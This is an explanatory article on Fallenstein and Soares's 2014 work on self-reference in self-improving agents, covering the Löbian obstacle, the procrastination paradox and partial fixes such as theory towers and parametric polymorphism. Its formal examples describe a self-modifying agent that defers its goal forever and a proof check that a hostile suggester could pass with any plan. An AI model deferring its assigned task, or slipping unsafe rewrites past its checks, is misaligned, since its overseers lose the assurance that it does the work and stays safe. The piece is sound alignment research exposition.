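# Fallenstein and Soares on Self-Reference Problems in Self-Improving Agents

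## The paper's model of an agent that rewrites itself

A self-improving agent is a program that can change its own code, or build a replacement for itself, to pursue its goals better. It must first judge what the new version will do, even though that version may well reason better than it does. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, studied an agent that rewrites itself only when it has a formal proof that the rewrite is, in a precise sense, safe. They found that such an agent can put off a task forever if it trusts its successor's proofs too freely (the procrastination paradox), and that it cannot approve even plainly safe rewrites if it relies on a standard mathematical theory (the Löbian obstacle).

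Fallenstein and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI released the text as a working paper in May 2014 and reported, in a note dated 14 May in its announcement *New paper*, that AGI-14 had accepted it. AGI-14 was the seventh conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and took place in Quebec City from 1 to 4 August 2014. The paper is on pages 21 to 32 of the proceedings. Laurent Orseau, whose framework the paper builds on, was one of the proceedings' three editors.

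### An agent inside its environment

Most formal models of general intelligence separate the agent from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and they don't interact in any other way. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's computation happens outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can damage it, and it has unlimited time to compute. If someone built AIXI literally as defined, it would compute forever and never act.

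Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removed the line in two steps. First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy (its rule for acting), but the environment decides which policy the agent actually ends up with, so the agent can be mortal. Then they let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so that the agent can never have more memory or processing power than its world has to offer. Actions and observations drop out of the mathematics at this point, and only a sequence of policies remains:

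V(past) = Σ ρ(π | past) · [γ · u(past, π) + V(past, π)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π as the next policy, given the past sequence of policies, u is the utility of the resulting history, and γ is a discount factor that keeps the total finite. The sum runs over all possible next policies. The best agent is the starting program with the highest V among those no longer than a fixed number of bits. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it (its "heart") survives. Stray patterns drifting in from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch is one that learns to dodge them.

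An agent that rewrites itself faces a problem of self-reference, because working out the consequences of its actions is also something it does in the world. Orseau and Ring noticed this problem and avoided it by using a formula that scores every candidate program from outside and selects the one with the highest score. The selected program may or may not handle self-reference well.

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent itself faces the same choice. AIXI assumes that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility. An embedded agent must convince itself that its future versions will behave well, because they are part of its environment. Treating them this way also lets it compare a radical redesign, such as spreading itself over many computers, with leaving its code alone, using the same tools for both.

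### Why proof

The idea of studying this through proof came from an earlier MIRI project. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the research and refined it at two workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. The 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* released their draft. A design "tiles" if its agents approve an unlimited series of successors with the same design and goals, much as one tile shape repeats across a floor.

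The post argues for proof because risk accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred rewrites would carry a chance of about 63%. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves some such chance at every step. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, and if those are true, further proofs from them add no risk of this kind. The early rewrites would also take place inside a computer chip, one of the most predictable environments available.

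Nobody involved expected a real AI to run on proof alone. The post concedes that formal logic fits most of the world badly, and compares the work to asking how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. An answer would be a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who has no answer has not understood the game. One commenter objected that the model might be only one of 10 billion roughly equally likely designs for AI, so work on it would have a tiny chance of mattering. The reply was that a formal model, even a wrong one, lets people say exactly what it cannot do and why. This is a fair defence of the model as a way of finding problems, but it leaves open whether other designs share them.

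Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons for modeling an agent that uses proofs. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, even if it may be a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence that a future version's code has some property. Second, they expect much of their analysis to have counterparts in systems that do not use proofs.

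In the tiling draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also set a condition that any answer must meet, which they named the Vingean principle after the writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must judge a smarter successor without working out in advance everything the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that could check its successor's choice in every scenario would already know all those choices, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. The principle rules out backwards induction, the standard method of game theory, which solves the last move first and works back.

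A later theorem shows what the principle is meant to exclude. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave a short proof that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all possible observations in one enormous maximisation and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. They were dissatisfied with the theorem because such an agent has no later decisions to trust.

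*Agent Foundations*, MIRI's technical agenda, came out after the AGI-14 paper. It calls reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner "Vingean reflection" and lists the Löbian obstacle as an open technical problem, citing a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for details. MIRI's *New report*, which announced that report as the fourth of six on the agenda, repeats that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, and adds that the usual framework of expected-utility maximisation does not respect the Vingean principle.

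### Theories, proofs and two theorems

The model uses two concepts from logic, theories and proofs. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. Peano arithmetic is a theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is a theory of sets in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but a short program can check one.

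A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if T is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which no consistent T can do.

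The theorem also yields a consistent theory that is not sound, namely Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new axiom is false, but it causes no contradiction because Peano arithmetic cannot refute it.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 goes further. Let φ be any statement, and suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Then T proves φ. This follows from Gödel's theorem. Add "not φ" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "the enlarged theory is consistent". So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

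We would like a mathematician or machine to be able to accept in general that whatever its theory T proves is true. But for any particular sentence φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ anyway.

### The suggester and the proof check

Fallenstein and Soares simplify Orseau and Ring's framework to a single decision. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set and chooses one action a from another finite set. A policy is a function from observations to actions. An action includes both the agent's outward behavior, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in. Rewriting its code is therefore an action like any other, as is leaving the code unchanged.

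A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. It contains essentially everything the agent believes about the world. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it, and never has to calculate EU for any particular case.

The agent has a fallback policy f, an ordinary program that supplies a default action f(o) for every observation. It also has a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester looks at o and returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T such as ZFC, of the target theorem:

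EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

The agent then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is faulty or the suggester has returned an error, the agent does f(o). This resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

If the theorems of T are true, the agent never does worse than the fallback f, even if the suggester is incompetent or adversarial. The agent either takes the fallback action, and so does exactly as well as f, or takes an action for which T proves the inequality. Fallenstein and Soares connect the two parts to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an AGI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent probably beneficial, and the fallback, which can be as cautious as "do nothing", is meant to make it almost certainly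 not destructive.

The guarantee depends on EU, though. If EU misdescribes the world or assigns high utility to the wrong things, a valid proof of the target theorem can still allow a terrible action.

### Valuing a rewrite

Suppose now that action a has the effect, among others, that the agent will use a new policy π′ from the next step on. The parent needs a value for a. Let P′(o′) be the probability that the successor's next observation is o′. A further probability, P′(∗), covers the case in which the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that "observe, then act" no longer describes what happens. An embedded agent cannot assume that this never occurs. EU′ plays the same part at the next step as EU at this one, and EU′(∗) is the value of a breakdown. The first assumption is that T proves:

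(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

where the sum runs over all next observations. The rewrite is worth the average of what follows from it.

The case that matters most is a successor of the same kind, with its own suggester, its own proof check and its own fallback policy f′. The second assumption is that T proves:

(2) P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

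Formula (2) means that if the parent rewrote itself and the successor then only followed its new fallback, the result would be at least as good as the parent's old fallback. The formula does not account for anything the successor's suggester might propose.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the old fallback be worth 0.50, and let the successor face two possible observations.

| What happens next | Probability | Value under the new fallback | Value if the successor finds something better |
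|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary breaks down | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First observation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second observation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility | | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The new fallback alone gives 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.52, which is more than 0.50, so formula (2) holds. If the successor's suggester finds an action worth 0.8 on the first observation, the total rises to 0.62. The parent does not need to know what this action is or that it exists.

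What the parent does have to exclude is a successor that does worse than f′. The margin here is only 0.02. A successor that scored 0.5 instead of 0.6 on the first observation would bring the total down to 0.47, and the parent should then have kept its old fallback. So the parent needs one more line, again as a theorem of T:

(3) for every next observation o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

The target theorem follows from (1), (2) and (3) by simple arithmetic, so the parent may rewrite itself. The model also satisfies the Vingean principle through line (3), which concerns the successor's design and lists none of its choices.

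The first two formulas depend on the environment and on a sensible choice of f′. Line (3) is harder than it looks. The designers' two-case argument for trusting the original agent seems to apply word for word to its successor, but it assumes that the theorems of the agent's theory are true. Although the designers could simply believe this about T, the parent has to prove it about the theory its successor uses.

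## Two cases: a successor with the same theory, and a button that is never pressed

To prove line (3), the parent needs a way to treat its successor's theorems as true. Fallenstein and Soares first give it one by assumption. Call the successor's theory T′. They suppose that T proves the soundness schema for T′, which has one axiom for each formula φ(n) about whole numbers:

(4) for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

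Observations and actions come from finite sets, so numbers can stand for them, and the schema also covers claims about an observation paired with an action:

(5) for every o′ and a′, if T′ proves φ(o′, a′), then φ(o′, a′)

Let φ(o′, a′) be the claim that EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). This is the target theorem that the successor's suggester must prove.

Next the parent reads the successor's code. The proof check there leaves only two possibilities, so T proves:

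(6) for every o′, either T′ proves φ(o′, π′(o′)), or π′(o′) = f′(o′)

If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If it takes some other action, (5) turns "T′ proves it" into "it is true". So in both cases:

(7) for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

This is line (3), now proved in T, so the parent may rewrite itself. The proof uses the soundness schema only once, to move from "proved" to "true".

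### The same theory for both agents

An agent that improves some detail of its code has no obvious reason to change its axioms, so the natural choice is T = T′. Logicians can write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes the soundness schema for itself. They use the diagonal lemma, a standard device for building sentences that refer to themselves.

The problem appears when φ(n) is the false statement 0 = 1. Formula (4) then becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T also proves that 0 = 1 is false, so T proves that it does not prove 0 = 1, which means T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the target theorem for every action, so a hostile suggester could get any plan past the proof check.

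Restricting the schema to the formulas the agent uses, those about EU′, does not help. By Löb's theorem, if T proves (5) about its own proofs, then T proves φ(o′, a′) for every observation and every action. No action would then be worse than the new fallback, which would make it the worst possible policy. In the invented numbers used earlier, the new fallback was worth 0.6 after the first observation, so T would prove that every other action the successor could take then, including wrecking the laboratory, is worth at least 0.6. If T could also prove that wrecking the laboratory is worth 0.1, it would contradict itself.

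Plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, avoids this because it does not prove (4) about itself. If both agents use ZFC, the parent can still prove (6), so it knows that its successor will depart from the fallback only if it has a valid ZFC proof. But the parent cannot derive (7) from this, so the rewrite fails the proof check. This failure, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor is an unchanged copy of the parent, and even though the designers, who believe ZFC's theorems, can see that the rewrite is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that a machine about to modify itself cannot even affirm that its reasoning so far is sound.

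In a model this small, the parent could get around the obstacle by running the successor's suggester on every possible observation in advance and checking each proof. It would then have each inequality directly, so it would not need to trust ZFC in general. But the parent would be working out everything its successor will do, which the Vingean principle rules out.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle for a chain of agents. If each agent must prove that creating its successor will achieve the goal, each successor's theory must be weaker than the one before. The book also argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumed probabilities. That is a fair criticism of relying on proof in general, but the obstacle would remain even if the agent knew its environment perfectly, because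 it concerns what one theory can prove about another. In 2025, Demski and colleagues still named Löb's theorem as the source of serious obstacles for proof-based agents.

### The button

Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on many details of how formal proofs work, so the trouble might arise only because the agent uses such proofs. Fallenstein and Soares reply with an example that needs hardly any logic. An agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

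The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that someone will press it later. Either way, it concludes, the button will be pressed, so it can safely wait. At each later step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The model from the previous section reproduces this reasoning exactly. There is one observation, which can drop out of the notation, and there are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. The fallback f is to press. Writing π for whichever action the agent's design selects, the utilities are:

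EU(1) = 1

EU(0) = EU(π)

Waiting is worth as much as the agent's next choice, because the next step is the same situation again, and this equation serves as formula (1). Formula (2) compares the new fallback with the old one, and since both are "press", it becomes 1 ≥ 1. If T = T′ and the soundness schema holds, formula (7) gives EU(π) ≥ EU(f) = 1, so EU(0) ≥ 1 = EU(1), which is the target theorem for waiting. A suggester that offers this proof will succeed at every step, because nothing changes between steps.

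The equations alone do not show that anything has gone wrong. Once the agent always waits, π is 0, and the equation for waiting reduces to EU(0) = EU(0). Any value satisfies it, including the 1 that the agent has "proved". The actual value is zero only because the agent's stated goal is for the button to be pressed, and it never is.

The agent cannot use this proof if it reasons in ZFC instead of the self-trusting theory. It has no approved alternative to its fallback, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any other sound theory would also solve it, provided that EU(0) correctly expresses the goal. If a sound theory approved waiting, the agent would wait at every step, and the theorem that waiting is worth at least 1 would be false.

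The good outcome depends partly on the choice of fallback. An agent that uses ZFC rejects all trusting rewrites. The rejected rewrite happens to be bad in this example, but in the earlier case it was a real improvement. Any remedy must therefore let the agent approve good rewrites without also letting it approve waiting forever.

### An endless series of theories

Consistent theories can also lead to endless waiting, as the inconsistent self-trusting theory did. Suppose the first agent uses a theory T₀, its successor T₁, the next T₂ and so on forever, where each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. No theory in the series has to prove its own soundness schema, so Gödel's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent.

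Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for series of this kind in their tiling draft. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two constructions in the draft of an infinite sequence of agents, each able to justify activating the next. The agents' theories can get weaker along the sequence, but no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. However, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that the theories in the draft's series where each proves the next one sound are consistent but not sound themselves, which is a serious defect.

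Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that every series of this kind has the same defect. If the theories extend Peano arithmetic and each proves the next sound, then each has only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" that you can't reach by counting from zero in a finite number of steps.

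Such models exist even for plain Peano arithmetic. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives the usual argument. It adds to the axioms an endless list of statements that some number x is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. Any finite part of this list is true of some ordinary number. By the compactness theorem, the axioms and the whole list then have a model together, and in that model x cannot be an ordinary number. Peano arithmetic also has the standard model, but the theories in the series do not, and the button example shows why.

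Agent n waits if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ can prove that agent n + 1 either presses the button, or waits because Tₙ₊₁ proves that a still later agent will press it. Since Tₙ treats the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ as true, it proves that some agent after agent n presses the button in either case. Agent n therefore waits. The same argument applies to every n, so all of the agents wait.

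Each of these decisions to wait rests on a particular finite proof, which even Peano arithmetic can verify. T₀ therefore proves that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on for every ordinary number. It also proves that some agent presses the button. No formal contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can mention only finitely many of the waiting agents individually. But any model of T₀ must contain an agent who presses, and that agent's number cannot be an ordinary number, so the button is pressed "eventually" only at a step that is never reached in real time.

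*Vingean Reflection*, an online list of open problems, describes the consequence for Marcello's Waterfall, a design named after Herreshoff that comes from the tiling draft. An agent of this design believes that its future self will achieve the goal, so it is always willing to put the goal off.

In an online discussion of the result, one commenter raised two technical doubts. The commenter first pointed out that the proof assumes a series that arithmetic can define, but granted that an AI would need such a series anyway. The commenter also argued that a series like this was never going to be useful, because its theories collapse into one. T₀ does contain all the theorems of the later theories, which seems to leave no reason to use them. The reply was that an agent using T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀, so the weaker theories are useful. The objection would also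 rule out every sound theory, since adding the statement "this theory is consistent" to a sound theory always gives a stronger one.

### Objections about infinite time

Many readers find the paradox hard to take seriously because it seems to need infinitely many agents. One commenter compared it to a recursion without a base case, because each agent's argument depends on the next agent's and no agent ever presses the button. If the chain is well-founded, meaning the agents cannot pass the task along forever, then some agent presses it. This could be the case because the universe is finite or because the first agent builds such a limit into its successors. Another commenter doubted that agents could pass a task along forever in real life, and thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems, since so many systems of reasoning fail on them.

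The respondent conceded that the problem is one of infinite buck-passing. But the goal of the research was an endless sequence of AIs, each of which trusts the next. Such a sequence would solve the tiling problem if it did not also lead the agents to prove that someone will press a button that nobody presses. The doubter offered their own reason for caring. A person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, even with infinite time, so a formal system that misses this has failed to capture how people reason.

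A stronger reply is that the agent waits because it expects a successor at every step, whether or not the world is infinite. If the world ends at step 1,001, the agents will have kept waiting and never pressed the button. A limit that the agent knows about does remove the paradox, because an agent at the last step has no successor to leave the task to. But if the limit comes from a finite sequence of ever weaker theories, the agents will also run out of rewrites that they can justify.

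Another reader suggested making the timing part of the goal by requiring a step at which the button goes from unpressed to pressed. The parent still waits, because it reasons that its successor will either bring about such a step or have a proof that one comes later, and either would satisfy the goal.

The more promising suggestion is to restrict the utility function. In the original example a press is worth 1 however late it comes, but endless waiting is worth 0, so the value jumps at infinity. A continuous utility function has no such jump, because events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. Discounting has this effect. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.9, so that a press after ten steps is worth about 0.35. The equation for waiting becomes:

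EU(0) = 0.9 · EU(π)

Formula (2) now requires 0.9 ≥ 1, which is false, so the proof that waiting is acceptable fails before the question of trust arises. If the agent always waits, then EU(0) = 0.9 · EU(0), so EU(0) = 0. This value now follows from the equation, whereas previously it had to come from the stated goal. But this helps only if the theory is consistent. An agent whose theory proves its own soundness could still prove that 0.9 ≥ 1.

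A defender of the problem, when asked whether this settles the matter, thought a continuous utility function might be the right choice but was not sure. The defender asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who says no has a utility function that the restriction rules out.

A participant in a separate discussion proposed a milder condition and concluded that the paradox was not a severe problem. The condition requires that whenever a history of the world fails the goal, some finite initial part of that history already makes the failure certain. "Civilisation lasts indefinitely" and Fallenstein's example, "Do not destroy the world", meet this condition because any failure happens at a particular step. "Press the button eventually" does not, because no finite period of waiting rules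 out a later press.

For goals that meet this condition, a consistent theory is enough, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world. Suppose a theory proves that the agent's plan never destroys the world, but the plan would destroy it at step 40. Simulating the first 40 steps would then give a proof in the same theory that the world is destroyed, so the theory would be inconsistent. The condition therefore removes the paradox for goals about preventing something, but does so by excluding goals about getting something done at an unspecified time, such as finding a cure for a disease. A designer can bring these back by setting a deadline, since an agent can visibly fail to "press by step 1,000", but then someone has to choose the deadline in advance.

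## Partial solutions and what each gives up

No consistent theory of the usual kind can prove its own soundness schema, so a parent must rely on something weaker to approve a successor. Fallenstein, Soares and others found several ways to do this. Some change the theory the successor uses. Others restrict the theorems the parent accepts from it, or the goals the agents may have.

### A finite tower

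Fallenstein and Soares begin with the simplest repair, which comes from the tiling draft. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ. No theory in the sequence asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent. The theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by forming unions or sets of all subsets. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

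A parent that uses T₇ can prove line (3) for a successor that uses T₆, which can approve a successor that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses plain ZFC and faces the Löbian obstacle again. The parent cannot show that an exact copy of itself is safe, because the copy would also use T₇, so even a successor that is otherwise unchanged must drop a level to weaker axioms.

An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016, suggested roughly that an agent could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that finite towers help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. He said the aim was to find out why the best models of abstract reasoning cannot handle self-reference, which a large supply of trust would not explain. The adviser also suggested an agent made of modules,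 which could improve some of its parts as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried this and that it did not help.

The tower can also go past every finite level, with a theory that combines everything in the finite levels below it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, mention that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such towers. An agent that starts with this theory can choose any finite level for its successor, so its designers need not fix the number of rewrites, but the agent fixes a limit at its first rewrite. Starting even higher only postpones that choice, because ordinals label the levels, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

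### Herreshoff's endless descent

The draft behind *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also contains a series that never runs out, which is Herreshoff's waterfall. The numbering now goes up as the agents rewrite themselves. One can build the series by letting each Tₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and the following axioms, one for each statement φ:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ

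ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Whole numbers can encode proofs, and a computer can check whether a given number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no number does. Each agent using Tₙ can then verify this for its own n and treat every theorem of Tₙ₊₁ as true, so it can approve its successor.

These theories are not obviously consistent. Suppose that ZF were inconsistent and that some number N encoded the contradiction. The extra axioms of T_N would then have no effect, so T_N would amount to Peano arithmetic. The theory before it would be Peano arithmetic plus trust in T_N, and so on back to T₀, giving a finite sequence of sound theories. This argument can be formalized in ZF, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.

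Suppose T₀ contained a contradiction. ZF could verify that too, and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent as long as ZF is, and the same reasoning applies to the later theories.

If ZF is consistent, every agent in the chain falsely believes that ZF contains a contradiction. The condition in the axioms then holds for every n and the trust never ends, but a variant of Gödel's argument lets each theory prove that the condition fails for some n. If someone offers such an agent a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one, the agent can prove that the program will press the button, although the search will never end. The theorem on infinite series of theories implies that the agent also puts off pressing the button itself.

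### Trusting only what a failed check could refute

Fallenstein's 2013 report found an infinite series of theories that are all sound. Each Tₙ proves a restricted soundness schema for the next theory:

(8) for every k, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k)

The restriction requires φ(k) to have the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can decide ψ for any given k and ℓ. For a particular k, this is a Π1 statement, a claim that every number passes some mechanical check, so one failed check refutes it.

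This limited trust requires only that Tₙ₊₁ be consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π1 statement, some check would fail, and Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that it fails by tracing the computation, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. In the AGI-14 proceedings, Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe a series in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.

One such series comes from changing Herreshoff's axioms so that Tₙ asserts only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, under the same condition on n as before. The earlier argument still shows that all the theories are consistent if ZF is. Since the new axioms assert only consistency, they are true, so the theories are sound and no longer prove the false statement about ZF.

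If a computer can simulate the world, "the AI never destroys the world" is a Π1 statement, because it is true exactly when a computable check passes at every time ℓ. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not Π1, because no single check can refute it. A parent that uses (8) therefore cannot act on its successor's proof that someone will press the button, so its argument for waiting fails and it presses the button itself.

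The target theorem compares expected utilities, so it does not have the right form as it stands. Fallenstein and Soares split the utility by time to fix this. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a after observation o. Let γₜ be the weight of that step. The new target theorem is:

(9) Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t)

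Both sums run over all future steps, so nobody can check (9) by adding them up. But the weights limit how much the far future can matter. Let them be 1/2 for step 0, 1/4 for step 1, 1/8 for step 2 and so on. After the terms for steps 0 to m, all the remaining weights together come to (1/2)ᵐ⁺¹. With these weights, (9) is equivalent to:

(10) for all m and m′: Σ_{t ≤ m} γₜ · EU(o, a, t) + (1/2)ᵐ⁺¹ ≥ Σ_{t ≤ m′} γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t)

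The left side is the best case for action a, with a utility of 1 at every step after m, and the right side is the worst case for the fallback, with a utility of 0 at every step after m′. If a is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every m and m′.

If a is worse than the fallback, a finite calculation will show it. Suppose a is worth 0.50 in total and the fallback 0.60. After five steps the remaining weight is 1/32, or about 0.031. The left side is then at most 0.531 and the right side at least 0.569, so the check fails. Each check compares two fractions, provided that the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are rational numbers that a computer can calculate. So (10) is a Π1 statement, and an agent that uses Tₙ can accept it from a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. Fallenstein and Soares omit the rest of the proof for lack of space, but say it gives a result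 like the one for their original model.

This is the best of the solutions in the working paper, because it allows unlimited rewrites and the agents believe nothing false. However, it requires goals that can be expressed with discounting. With the weights above, everything after the first ten steps counts for less than 0.001 in total. Slower discounting only delays the step after which the total is that small.

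### A countdown of unknown length

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets the parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never identify. Call the resulting theory Tκ. Its trust axioms, one for each formula φ, are:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

The parent accepts a slightly weaker version of each theorem that the successor proves. If the successor proves that something is safe for κ steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for κ − 1 steps.

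If the theory without the axioms is sound, then the axioms are true for every whole number κ, by induction. When κ is 0, they have no effect, so all theorems of Tκ are true when read with κ = 0. If all theorems are true when read with κ = n, then the axioms are true when read with κ = n + 1, because with that value the axioms are exactly this claim. All theorems of Tκ are therefore also true when read with κ = n + 1.

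Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axiom yields φ(κ − 1), not φ(κ). The important case is the formula 0 = 1, which does not contain κ. Here the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Tκ would prove its own consistency if it could prove κ > 0, but it cannot do so, because its axioms are also true for κ = 0.

Suppose each agent acts only on a proof in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. The parent considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the parent checks that the present step is safe. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and the axiom lets it conclude that the world will be safe for the κ − 1 steps after the present one. That makes κ safe steps in total, so the parent approves. The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor,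 so no agent has to move to a weaker theory.

Since Tκ is sound for every κ, the designers can conclude that the world stays safe forever. An agent in the chain can prove safety only for κ steps, and as far as it knows, its later successors may reason in an inconsistent theory. It can still approve the rewrite because its goal covers only those κ steps.

That is also the main limitation, because the designers must be able to divide the goal into time steps and state it as "all is well for κ steps". They can't do this with a goal like "press the button eventually". Expected utility causes another difficulty. If an agent adds up its utility over the first κ steps, the total is zero when κ is 0, so it can never prove that a plan is worth at least 0.5, or any other positive amount.

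Fallenstein worked on a stronger version that uses ordinals and allows goals such as "do this eventually, but you may wait a while before you choose a deadline". Separately, an online contributor tried to use ordinals to let the agents prove that their chain is infinite, but later withdrew the attempt. Some infinite ordinals have no immediate predecessor, so the proof has no κ − 1 to step down to.

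### Model polymorphism in a proof assistant

A related method, model polymorphism, replaces the special trust axioms with assumptions about very large sets. The May 2014 working paper does not include it. Soares wrote in 2016 that the method had been peer reviewed for an AGI conference, while MIRI traces it to a section of the 2015 report on Vingean reflection.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version in HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Programs of this kind are called proof assistants, and HOL4's logic is higher-order logic (HOL). They worked with two copies of that logic. "Outer HOL" is the logic HOL4 uses, and "inner HOL" is a description of the same logic as a mathematical object inside outer HOL.

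Kumar and colleagues had already proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all of its models. Assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a model in which statements of inner HOL mean the same as their outer counterparts. Any statement that inner HOL proves is therefore true in outer HOL.

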